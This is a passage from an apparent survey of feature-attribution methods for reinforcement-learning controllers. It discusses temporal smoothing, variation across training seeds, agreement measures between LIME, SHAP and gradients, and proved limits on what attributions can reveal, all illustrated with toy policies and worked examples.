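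The temporal index does not capture this distinction. Suppose one attribution follows a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.7 and a period of 35 steps, about one Swimmer stroke. It changes by 0.08 per step on average, which gives an index of 0.93. If the controller acted twice as often, the same movement would have an index of 0.96. A lower index can therefore mean only that the robot moves faster or acts less often.

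Bezold and colleagues tracked SHAP values over time for their compressor controller while varying either the demand or the pressure and holding the other constant. The attributions followed whichever input was changing, and those of the compressor levels stayed small. They interpret this as evidence of physically plausible control. The test does show that the controller responds to both inputs, but almost any controller that does so would produce a similar pattern, because the SHAP value of a constant input can change only through its interactions with the input that varies.

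Their controller also contains an LSTM, so its action can depend on what happened earlier. Its attributions could change between two moments with identical sensor readings, and this would reflect a real change in behaviour. Explaining such a policy requires recording its memory state along with the readings.

### Smoothing the attributions over time

One way to make a sequence of explanations steadier is to average it. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, do this for an LSTM that distinguishes falls from actions such as sitting down, using the positions of 25 body joints. Their method, T-SHAP, replaces each attribution with its average over a window of $2w + 1$ frames:

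$$\tilde\phi_{j,t} = \frac{1}{2w+1}\sum_{k=t-w}^{t+w}\phi_{j,k}$$

A study comparing standard SHAP with T-SHAP defines temporal variance as the average squared change in the attributions from one frame to the next, but reports it only in words, as "medium" stability for standard SHAP and "high" for T-SHAP.

They also tested faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked combinations of joint and frame and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. The faithfulness score (higher is better) was 0.89 for unsmoothed SHAP, 0.85 for $w = 1$, 0.91 for $w = 2$ and 0.93 for $w = 3$. They conclude that smoothing improves faithfulness, but the lightest smoothing scored worse than none. They chose $w = 2$ because a wider window can blur short movements.

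Smoothing may raise the scores without making the attributions more accurate. Neighbouring frames contain much of the same information, so masking one does little harm if the network can use the next. Smoothing tends to select runs of consecutive frames, and masking a whole run removes more information. This advantage wouldn't carry over to a policy that sees only the current state.

For such a policy, smoothing breaks efficiency at individual time steps, although Saleh and Tabatabaei state that it preserves the theoretical properties of Shapley values. Suppose the toy agent spends several steps at $(0.4, 0.4)$ and then several at $(-0.4, -0.4)$. In the first step after the switch, the action is −1 and the correct attributions are −0.7 and −0.3. A five-step window averages two steps from before the switch with three from after it, which gives −0.14 and −0.06. These add up to −0.2, the average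 action over the window, which the motor never carried out.

How much smoothing distorts an explanation depends on how quickly the robot acts. Over a 35-step Swimmer stroke, averaging over a centred five-step window reduces the height of a smooth wave by only about 3%. But it cuts a one-step correction to a fifth of its size and spreads it over five steps, two of them before the correction happened. Short corrections like this may keep a robot such as Hopper upright. A centred window also needs future data, so it delays a live display. Saleh and Tabatabaei tried a running average that uses only past frames and got a score of 0.90, but this kind of average lags behind sudden changes.

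If the jitter comes from random sampling in the explainer, drawing more samples at each time step is better than smoothing, because it reduces the noise without blurring the timing. If the jitter comes from the policy, smoothing hides real behaviour. A smoothed curve can still be useful as a summary, but engineers should keep the original values for investigating particular moments.

### Retraining with another seed

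Two policies can behave identically but have different correct attributions, as the toy policy and its swapped-weight counterpart do. Two training runs could easily produce such a pair, because nothing in the agent's experience favours one policy over the other.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found this in trained networks. They trained 100 policies with different seeds to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi task with discrete actions. They showed that 82 of the policies behaved identically and always completed five jobs, using a program that checks every state a policy can reach. They then ranked the ten inputs by average gradient.

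The 21 policies in the published table have nine different rankings of the inputs, but the same five inputs are always at the top. A flag that marks the end of the episode always comes first, and the order of fuel and the taxi's two coordinates below it varies. The table includes only policies that share their ranking with at least one other, so the remaining policies may vary more.

Gross and colleagues say this raises the question of which explanation to trust. But each explanation may be right about its own policy, and a further test suggests that the policies were different. When five of the policies had to complete seven jobs instead of five, their chances of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. The test doesn't show whether the rankings could have predicted which policies would fail.

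The training algorithm can affect explanations more than the seed does. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. For each agent, they added up the attributions of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle. Agents trained with the same algorithm had much more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms, even when their scores were similar. Separation between the algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

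In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the attribution in agents trained with DQN or the related QR-DQN, and about 20% in those trained with PPO or A2C. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. The difference in attributions therefore reflected a real difference between the policies. But totals for whole objects are probably steadier than attributions for single sensor readings, so this result doesn't show that a ranking of Swimmer's eight readings would stay the same after retraining.

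There seems to be little published evidence on how explanations differ between continuous-action policies retrained to the same return. Engelhardt and colleagues came fairly close to this comparison when they retrained Hopper agents, each without one reading, and most recovered much of the original agent's return. An agent can't use a reading it never receives, so policies with fairly similar returns can rely on different readings. But these agents had different inputs, not just different seeds.

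A direct test would be to train perhaps ten Swimmer agents with different seeds, keep those with nearly equal returns, and explain them all at the same states with the same background data. Using states and background data from each agent's own episodes would add another source of difference. Repeating each explanation with new random samples would show how much of the remaining variation comes from the explainer and how much from the policies.

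## Whether LIME, SHAP and gradient methods agree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They found that 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. LIME, SHAP and gradients measure different things, so for a policy, some of this conflict disappears once their attributions are converted to a common form.

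### Six measures of agreement

The data scientists mainly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these answers. Four of them use only the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions.

Suppose one method gives three Swimmer readings attributions of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 for a torque, and another gives the same readings 0.3, −0.4 and −0.1. The other five readings have attributions close to zero. The table gives the scores for this pair of explanations with $k = 3$, and the last two measures use only these three readings.

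| Measure | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that both methods include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |
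| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the rankings | 0.5 |

Spearman's correlation for $n$ features is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$.

Since the same pair of explanations can score anything from 0 to 1, a claim that two methods agree means little without the name of the measure and a comparison with chance. Two random rankings of $n$ features have an expected top-$k$ feature agreement of $k/n$. Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ for a dataset with seven features, where random rankings would score 0.71 on average and could not score below 0.6. The data scientists typically looked at the top five to ten features, which would be most or all of Swimmer's eight state readings. Rank correlation averages zero for random rankings, but with only eight readings it reaches 0.5 by chance about one time in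 ten.

### One action dimension at a time

An analyst should calculate agreement separately for each action dimension, because averaging attributions across dimensions first can hide a complete conflict. Suppose one method gives sensor reading A an importance of 0.6 and reading B 0.1 for the first torque, and the reverse for the second. Another method swaps these values for both torques. Both methods then give each reading an average importance of 0.35, even though they disagree about which reading matters more for each torque.

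Averaging the agreement scores afterwards also loses information. For the docking vessel's five actions, an average rank correlation of 0.6 could mean moderate agreement on all five, or identical rankings for four and a fully reversed ranking for the fifth.

### A slope and a difference from a reference

At $(0.4, 0.4)$, the toy policy $a = \mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$ is saturated, and the methods give very different numbers:

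| Method | $\theta$ | $\omega$ | What the values measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME with a very narrow kernel | 0 | 0 | Effect of a slight further change |
| LIME with two bins | 1.4 | 0.6 | Effect of moving to the other bin |
| KernelSHAP, two visited states as background | 0.7 | 0.3 | Share of the difference from the mean action |
| Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | Share of the difference from the action at $(0, 0)$ |

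All four rows are correct because each method measures something different, but an engineer who sees only the first and third might conclude that one method has failed.

Attributions based on slopes can disagree with those based on differences from a reference, even where the policy is exactly linear. At $(-0.05, 0.2)$, the action is 0.1 and the slopes are 2 for the angle and 1 for the angular velocity, so a gradient ranks the angle first and gives it a positive sign. KernelSHAP gives −0.1 for the angle and 0.2 for the angular velocity, which reverses both the ranking (a rank correlation of −1) and the angle's sign. The signs differ because raising the angle would raise the torque, but the angle is below its average and so lowers the torque relative to the mean action.

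### Converting slopes into contributions

To compare the two fairly, the analyst can multiply each slope by the reading's distance from its mean in the background data, $\bar b_j$:

$$c_{j,k} = \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j}\,(s_j - \bar b_j)$$

At $(-0.05, 0.2)$, this gives $2 \times (-0.05) = -0.1$ and $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, which are exactly the KernelSHAP values. All six measures now equal 1. The same conversion works for LIME's coefficients if LIME uses the raw readings. If it standardises the readings first, the distance must also be in standard deviations.

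The conversion fails at a motor's limit. The slopes at $(0.4, 0.4)$ are zero, so the converted attributions are also zero. Sarpong and Commey give a smoother example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The output differs from its value at zero by 0.993, but the gradient multiplied by the input is only 0.034. Integrated gradients recover the full 0.993.

The converted attributions for a torque should add up to the action minus the mean action, which gives a simple check on the conversion. For the toy policy, both are 0.1 at $(-0.05, 0.2)$, but at $(0.4, 0.4)$ the attributions add up to 0 while the action minus the mean action is 1. Such a gap means the policy bends or saturates somewhere between the state and the background data. A matching total doesn't guarantee that the individual attributions are right, since errors in them can cancel.

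Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP are easier to compare because both divide a difference in action. Their values at $(0.4, 0.4)$ still differ slightly, although both sets sum to 1. KernelSHAP replaces whole readings, so it queries combinations such as $(0.4, -0.4)$. Integrated gradients move both readings together in a straight line, which keeps the angle and the velocity equal throughout. Using the two visited states as references for integrated gradients, instead of $(0, 0)$, doesn't remove the gap, since the values still average 0.67 and 0.33.

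Both methods must use the same reference. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching integrated gradients from an all-zero reference to a mean reference could change the sign of most features' attributions. When the methods share a reference and an output, their attributions are in the same units, so the analyst can compare their sizes directly. For the toy policy, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP differ by 0.03 for each reading, which is more informative than a rank correlation of 1.

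### Comparisons on ships, a path follower and aircraft

Several studies have put these methods side by side on continuous-action policies, but they provide little numerical evidence of agreement.

Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021), in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, applied KernelSHAP, LIME and linear model trees to a PPO agent that docks a ship. Their abstract mentions that they discuss the methods' properties and suitability, but it gives no agreement score. Gjærum and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME, unlike the trees, can be too slow for real-time robotics.

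For nine readings and 100 background states, KernelSHAP needs about 51,000 queries to evaluate every subset. LIME needs 5,000 if it draws that many samples, and a tree needs none once it is built. The policy network in Gjærum and colleagues' docking study has two hidden layers of 400 units, so one query takes about 166,000 multiplications and a full KernelSHAP explanation takes about 8 billion. A modern graphics card can do that in well under a second, so computing time is a weaker objection than it was in 2021, except on a small onboard computer.

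The methods also use different reference points. The tree's attributions depend on each reading's distance from zero. Measuring from the background mean instead would make them more comparable with SHAP values, provided that the mean state falls in the same leaf as the state being explained.

Gradients and SHAP could disagree for no useful reason about one of that agent's nine inputs, a flag that switches on when the ship touches an obstacle, which ends the episode. The flag is therefore off whenever the agent has to act, so training can barely adjust the network's response to it. A gradient for the flag would probably reflect the network's random starting weights. If the flag was off in both the explained state and the background data, KernelSHAP would give it exactly zero, which is the better answer for an engineer interested in normal operation.

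*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also applied LIME and SHAP to PPO agents with nine readings and five actions. It examined two models and trained one of them with several learning rates. Its abstract reports that the methods gave insight into how each reading contributed to each action, but doesn't report how well LIME and SHAP agreed.

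In another NTNU master's thesis, *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), Carbone approximated a path-following policy trained with DDPG, using trees with linear or quadratic formulas in their leaves. Deeper trees matched the policy better but were harder to read. The linear trees' contributions appeared comparable to SHAP values, though this is a judgement rather than a score. Path following may also make agreement more likely. If most of the readings are tracking errors that average about zero, a coefficient times a reading's value is close to the coefficient times the reading's distance from its mean, which is the SHAP value for a linear policy.

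van Zijl (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, reviews both LIME and SHAP. Its analysis of a DDPG agent that lands a simulated spacecraft uses SHAP, so it isn't evidence that the two methods agree. For a flight controller that keeps learning in the air, van Zijl instead converted SHAP values into slopes, using segments of 100 samples. This is the reverse of multiplying a slope by a distance, and it would allow a direct comparison with gradients or LIME coefficients. A slope fitted across many states is still an average, however, and can differ from the gradient in any one of them.

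### Gradients and SHAP on a compressor controller

Bezold and colleagues found that gradients and SHAP ranked the inputs to their compressor controller in largely the same order, but they judged this from bar charts and did not calculate an agreement score. They compared four setups with three to nine inputs each, and the SHAP averages came from 120 states with 1,024 background states. Having so few inputs weakens the evidence, because short rankings are more likely to match by chance. In the smallest setup, two random rankings of the three inputs would match completely one time in six.

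The gradients separated pressure from the other inputs more sharply than SHAP did, which may be due to how the inputs were scaled. Normalised pressure ranged from about −0.3 to 0.3, while forecast demand ranged from 0 to 1. If the values are evenly spread, the average distance from the mean is 0.15 for pressure and 0.25 for the forecast. In one setup, Bezold and colleagues found that the SHAP values of both inputs followed nearly straight lines, so each SHAP value should be roughly a slope times a distance. If the gradient for pressure were twice that for the forecast, its SHAP importance would then be only 1.2 times as large. Multiplying the gradients by these distances would show whether the methods still disagree once scaling is accounted for.

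This might also help explain why, in the three-compressor setup, SHAP ranked a compressor's level above the first forecast value and gradients did not. Bezold and colleagues suggest that interactions between inputs made the compressor levels more important in the larger setups. Another possibility is that the policy switches sharply as a compressor's level changes. Gradients computed at 800 random states could mostly miss a narrow switch, whereas SHAP compares actions on either side of it.

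Two methods with similar average rankings can also disagree about individual decisions. If the controller's response to pressure is close to linear, the gradient for pressure is about the same in every state, but the SHAP value for pressure is near zero when the pressure is near its average. In those states, the gradient would rank pressure first and SHAP could rank it last, even though both rank it first on average. Someone investigating one odd command needs to know how well the methods agree in that state.

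*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on a medical time-series network. It measures their agreement within each input channel separately from their agreement on the overall ranking of channels, where the correlation is very strong. Its main measure is Spearman's correlation, chosen to test whether the methods agree on when a channel is relevant, regardless of the size of the attributions. For a motor command, size usually matters too, so Spearman's correlation alone would be a poor choice.

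### Measured disagreement in supervised models

The most detailed agreement scores come from Krishna and colleagues, who studied classifiers. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on news text, photographs and two tabular datasets. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

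On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Agreement between methods from different pairs was consistently poor, as one would expect, since the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a reference. For a neural network trained on the seven-feature dataset, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several of the explained cases.

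Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity, because complex models are harder to approximate and each method may then be wrong in a different way. In their experiments, the methods disagreed about as much or more on neural networks as on logistic regression. But much of the conflict between slopes and contributions arises without any approximation error, as the linear part of the toy policy shows.

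The pattern was different for text, where the gradient methods correlated better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. In most comparisons, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank. Exact matches are harder with long inputs, so this result is weak evidence about a robot with eight readings.

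LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a sign agreement of 0.92. Both methods divided each image into the same regions and measured the effect of hiding them, which probably explains much of the agreement. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, was only 0.001. Agreement therefore seems to depend on whether two methods define features and their removal in the same way, at least as much as it depends on the model. LIME on raw readings and KernelSHAP define removal very differently, so the high image scores probably don't apply to policies.

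In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Finding out why two methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey (2026) offer a more systematic approach. They hold that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a reference, a path and a perturbation distribution. The path is the route that integrated gradients follow, and the perturbation distribution is the set of altered inputs that a method such as LIME samples. They propose four steps:

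1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare the value functions and references.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

Two methods explain the same policy output only if they explain the same action dimension at the same stage of the calculation. In van Zijl's spacecraft, the main engine fires only when its command is above zero. A reading that moves the command from −0.8 to −0.2 changes the network's output but does not affect the engine. Two methods will therefore conflict if one explains the command and the other explains the thrust. The same problem arises if one explains a torque before clipping and the other after.

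The choice of value function matters even when both methods calculate Shapley values, as KernelSHAP and causal SHAP did for the robot arm with a lever. To check for approximation error, the analyst can run each method twice on the same state and compare the results. If two LIME runs have a rank correlation of only 0.7, sampling noise alone may explain why the correlation between LIME and SHAP is no higher than 0.7.

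The four steps are useful, but the principle behind them is too strict. If two methods share all these choices, almost any remaining disagreement comes from estimation error, which reflects the explainer rather than the policy. An analyst who knows what each method measures can learn something about the policy from a conflict between different kinds of method. At $(0.4, 0.4)$, the slope of zero and the SHAP value of 0.7 together show that the angle helped push the motor to its limit and that a slight change in the angle would no longer matter.

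Agreement would not be hard to measure on a policy such as Swimmer's. An analyst could take 1,000 stored states and one background set, and compute KernelSHAP values from all subsets of the readings. The analyst would then multiply each reading's gradient and LIME slope by its distance from the background mean, and average integrated gradients over the background set. Rank correlation, sign agreement and the size of the differences for each torque would show how much disagreement remains after this conversion. Separate results for saturated and unsaturated states would show how much of it comes from the motors' limits.

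### Why agreement does not show faithfulness

At $(0.4, 0.4)$, LIME's bin coefficients and the KernelSHAP values for the toy policy score 1 on all six measures of agreement because both methods rely on the same two unvisited states. An engineer who wants to know which reading drives the agent in normal operation therefore can't use one method to check the other, since both would make the same mistakes.

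The compressor study has a similar weakness, because Bezold and colleagues used randomly generated states for both gradients and SHAP. If the real plant never reaches many of those states, both rankings could overstate the importance of the same input. Repeating the comparison on states recorded during operation would test the rankings better than adding a third method on the random states.

Methods can also agree because their calculations are closely related. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT, under one of its rules, can match integrated gradients for certain networks, and that GradientSHAP, like integrated gradients, averages gradients between a reference and the input. Agreement between such methods helps catch programming errors but adds little independent evidence about the network.

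Surrogates introduce another shared source of error. If an analyst saves time by computing both LIME and SHAP explanations from a linear model tree, which only approximates the policy, the explanations may closely agree on how the tree behaves but both be wrong about the policy.

Checking for agreement can still help an engineer decide where to examine the policy. If converted gradients and SHAP values match, the policy is probably close to linear between the explained state and the background data. If they differ, the engineer can query the policy at points between the two to find where it becomes nonlinear or saturates.

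## Proved limits on what feature attributions can show

Even when SHAP and integrated gradients agree exactly and have no sampling error, they may not show whether a slight increase in a sensor reading will raise or lower the action. Since 2022, several groups have proved limits of this kind for broad classes of attribution methods. Most of the theorems concern the worst case over a large set of models, so how much they matter for a motor controller depends on what else the engineer knows about the policy.

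### Two policies with one attribution

Policies A and B each take a single input $x$. Policy A outputs $x$. Policy B outputs $3x$ when $x \le 0.25$ and $1 - x$ when $x > 0.25$. The state to explain is $x = 0.5$, and the reference is $x = 0$.

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Policy B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

When a policy has only one reading as input, efficiency requires that reading's attribution to equal the whole difference between the policy's current action and its baseline action. SHAP and integrated gradients therefore return 0.5 for both policies, even though raising $x$ to 0.6 raises A's action and lowers B's.

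*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends to every attribution method with two properties. The first is efficiency, which the paper calls completeness. The second is a form of linearity. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each reading, then a reading's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

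In the theorem, an analyst sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of how the action responds when one reading moves by up to $\delta$, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true. Each is the lowest value over all the policies that fit the description. The conclusion is

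$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already gives a total of 1.

The theorem assumes that the reading can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the reference data lie more than $\delta$ from that value. It also assumes that the set of possible policies includes ones that combine the described behaviour near the state with linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks, whose outputs are piecewise linear, meet the condition on policies.

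The proof works because the policy can take any values outside the neighbourhood. If a policy outputs 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls with a slope of −1 between 0.4 and 0.6, as B does, a straight line from $0.5 - \phi$ at the reference to 0.6 at $x = 0.4$ gives it the attribution $\phi$, for any chosen $\phi$. This line has a slope of $(\phi + 0.1)/0.4$. If the policy has the same output at $x = 0.5$ but rises with a slope of 1 nearby, a line with a slope of $(\phi - 0.1)/0.4$ gives it the same attribution. Every attribution therefore fits both a rising and a falling policy. For several readings, Bilodeau and colleagues add up functions of this kind, and linearity lets them treat each reading separately.

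### Which assumptions hold for a controller

The result applies even to policies with few inputs, because the proof needs only one. Limiting the action's range doesn't help in the example either, because A and B both stay between −1 and 1. The theorem doesn't strictly cover tanh networks, because they can't produce B's sharp corner, but a tanh network can round off the corner and still decrease at 0.5.

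The analyst can choose the reference. A reference of 0.45 gives A an attribution of 0.05 and B an attribution of −0.05, which distinguishes them. On a robot, the state one time step earlier might serve as such a reference. The attributions would then explain only a small change in the action, which may not be the change the engineer asked about.

It also helps to know how sharply the policy can bend. Let $\beta$ be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. Integrated gradients average the gradient between the reference $s'$ and the state $s$, so dividing an attribution by the distance its reading travels gives an average slope. This average can't be far from the slope at the state:

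$$\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial s_j}(s) - \frac{\mathrm{IG}_j}{s_j - s'_j}\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|s - s'\|$$

For marginal SHAP with a single reference, the bound doubles when there are several readings. In the one-reading example, the average slope is 1 and the distance is 0.5, so the slope at the state lies between $1 - \beta/4$ and $1 + \beta/4$. This slope must be positive if $\beta$ is below 4, and a smooth policy can match B's slope of −1 only if $\beta$ is at least 8.

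Many controllers won't meet such a condition. The policy $\tanh(3x)$ has a $\beta$ of about 6.9, so the bound would not determine the sign, even though this policy is increasing everywhere. A clipped policy has no finite $\beta$ because it has corners.

A limit on the slope alone is much weaker. B's slope never exceeds 3 in size, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their result still holds when the policies have bounded slopes. Such a limit does rule out some cases. If no slope can exceed 1, an attribution of 0.5 in the example means the policy rose at the maximum rate all the way from the reference, but it could still turn downwards immediately after 0.5.

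Bilodeau and colleagues also state that using the gradient always gives the correct answer for small enough shifts. This needs a bound on $\beta$ too, because their proof fixes the policy before choosing the size of the shift. The policies $0$ and $Kx^2$ both have zero gradient at $x = 0$, but for any shift chosen in advance, a large enough $K$ makes the second policy's action change a lot.

### Average cases and trained networks

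A worst-case theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the attribution and the slope at $x = 1$ have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

The proof requires the reference readings to average zero, a condition that the statement omits and that makes a large difference. With $n = 2$ and a single reference at 0.9, the signs differ only when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.526, or about 1% of the time. The high error rate therefore depends on references far from the state.

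They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 explained examples for each. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would give the higher average output. The other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks.

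The first task probably makes SHAP look worse than it is. The test takes a larger attribution to mean that raising the feature raises the output, which can be wrong even for a linear model if the feature is below its reference. Integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum rather than its mean, which fits this explanation because no feature can be below its minimum. Dividing each attribution by the difference between the feature and its reference would have made the test fairer.

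### What an explanation rules out

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. The researchers start with all the functions in a class that give the observed output at the explained state, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity than the original set. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

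By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because bending the function in a tiny region around the state can give it the required gradient and leave it almost entirely unchanged. Bounding both the slope and how fast it changes makes the gradient informative, but bounding the slope alone does not. If the slope is bounded, a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated radius is also enough.

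SHAP uses outputs far from the state, but it has a similar problem. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points. SHAP values at a state depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that state. These points make up a small part of the input space, so a deep tree can adjust its outputs there and still fit almost any data elsewhere.

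In another of their examples, which resembles a robot whose readings move together, two features are always equal in the data. Changing the model's output where the features differ can change the SHAP values without changing the output for any real data point. For instance, the toy policies $\mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$ and $\mathrm{clip}(3\theta, -1, 1)$ give the same output whenever $\theta = \omega$ but can have different SHAP values. A developer can also deliberately build a model to mislead explainers that query unvisited states.

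Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. Their definition concerns what an explanation reveals about the whole function, but a gradient still gives the exact rate of change at the state itself. That is enough to predict the effect of a very small sensor error, provided the policy doesn't bend sharply within the error's range.

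Their results also show that a policy's actions can be close to linear even when its slope is far from constant. The policy $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so its gradient at 0.5 is useless for predicting the effect of raising $x$ by 0.1. The SHAP attribution at 0.5, relative to 0, is within 0.01 of 0.5. This predicts a rise of about 0.1, and the true rise is within about 0.02 of that. For changes of this size, SHAP is suitable when the policy's actions are nearly linear, while gradients are reliable only if the slopes are also nearly constant.

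### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

A linear explanation can also be accurate in one region and badly wrong in another. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and five other methods all fit a linear function to the model, but they use different sets of altered inputs and different measures of error.

Their "no free lunch" theorem uses the largest error, $d$, of the linear function that comes closest to the model over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. This is because the explanation is itself a linear function, so its error must reach $d$ at some point, and any neighbourhood containing that point will include the error.

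The best line for policy B between 0 and 1 is the constant 0.375, which is off by at most 0.375. A narrow LIME fit at $x = 0.5$ gives the line $1 - x$, which is exact from 0.25 to 1 but off by 1 at $x = 0$. The line through the reference and the state, $y = x$, is correct at both points but off by 0.5 at $x = 0.25$ and by 1 at $x = 1$.

If the policy is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. For a controller, it makes sense to measure $d$ only over states the agent visits, since a failure elsewhere may not matter in operation. Measured this way, $d$ is small when the policy is nearly linear along its usual trajectory. Small inputs and smooth activations don't make it small. A small $d$ doesn't guarantee a good explanation, as the sine example shows.

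Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. When they zeroed the features that each method ranked lowest, KernelSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients were among the best at identifying unimportant features. When they added Gaussian noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. Xiong and colleagues' game-playing agents showed a similar reversal between masking and noise.

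For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues recommend methods such as gradients and SmoothGrad because these return the coefficients of a linear model. This is a good reason to use them for finding slopes, but not for dividing the difference between two actions among the input features.

### Guidance and continuity

An engineer may want an explanation that shows how to change the action, such as which way to shift a reading so that a motor pushes harder. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies explanations that guide people towards a better decision, such as an approved loan. It requires the attribution to point in a direction where changing the input by at most a distance $\delta$ improves the output sufficiently, wherever such a direction exists. It proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method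 can meet this requirement and also vary continuously with the input.

The assumptions are mild. The benefit must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some improvement must be possible but not already achieved, and the inputs must be able to vary along a line longer than $\delta$.

Even the simple policy $a = x^2$ produces the conflict. Suppose the engineer wants to raise the action by 0.2 and can shift $x$ by up to 0.5. When $x$ is below −0.05, only decreasing it works, so the attribution must be negative, and when $x$ is above 0.05, only increasing it works, so the attribution must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where the engineer could shift $x$ in either direction but a zero attribution gives no direction.

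Smoothness and a bounded slope do not remove this conflict, because $x^2$ has both over any limited range. The conflict depends on whether the useful direction reverses, which never happens if the action always rises with the reading.

Fokkema and colleagues also prove that guidance can be continuous if the goal is a fixed output level and the set of inputs that reach it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The attribution is then the shift to the nearest such input. The toy policy $\mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$ meets this condition. At the saturated state $(0.4, 0.4)$, the smallest shift that lowers the action to 0.5 is −0.28 for $\theta$ and −0.14 for $\omega$. The gradient there is zero, so it gives no guidance. This calculation weights a unit of angle and a unit of angular velocity equally, so on a real robot the engineer would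 have to choose their relative scale.

Where two directions work, an explanation can list both. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of directions, which makes continuity easier to achieve. An explanation that gives only one direction may have to change suddenly between nearby states to provide useful guidance.

### One ranking for many retrained policies

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study global rankings of features across retrained models. They prove that if two models rank the same pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can match each model's own attributions, stay the same for every model, and put every pair of features in order. A ranking shared by both models can put that pair in only one order, which contradicts one model's attributions. They checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

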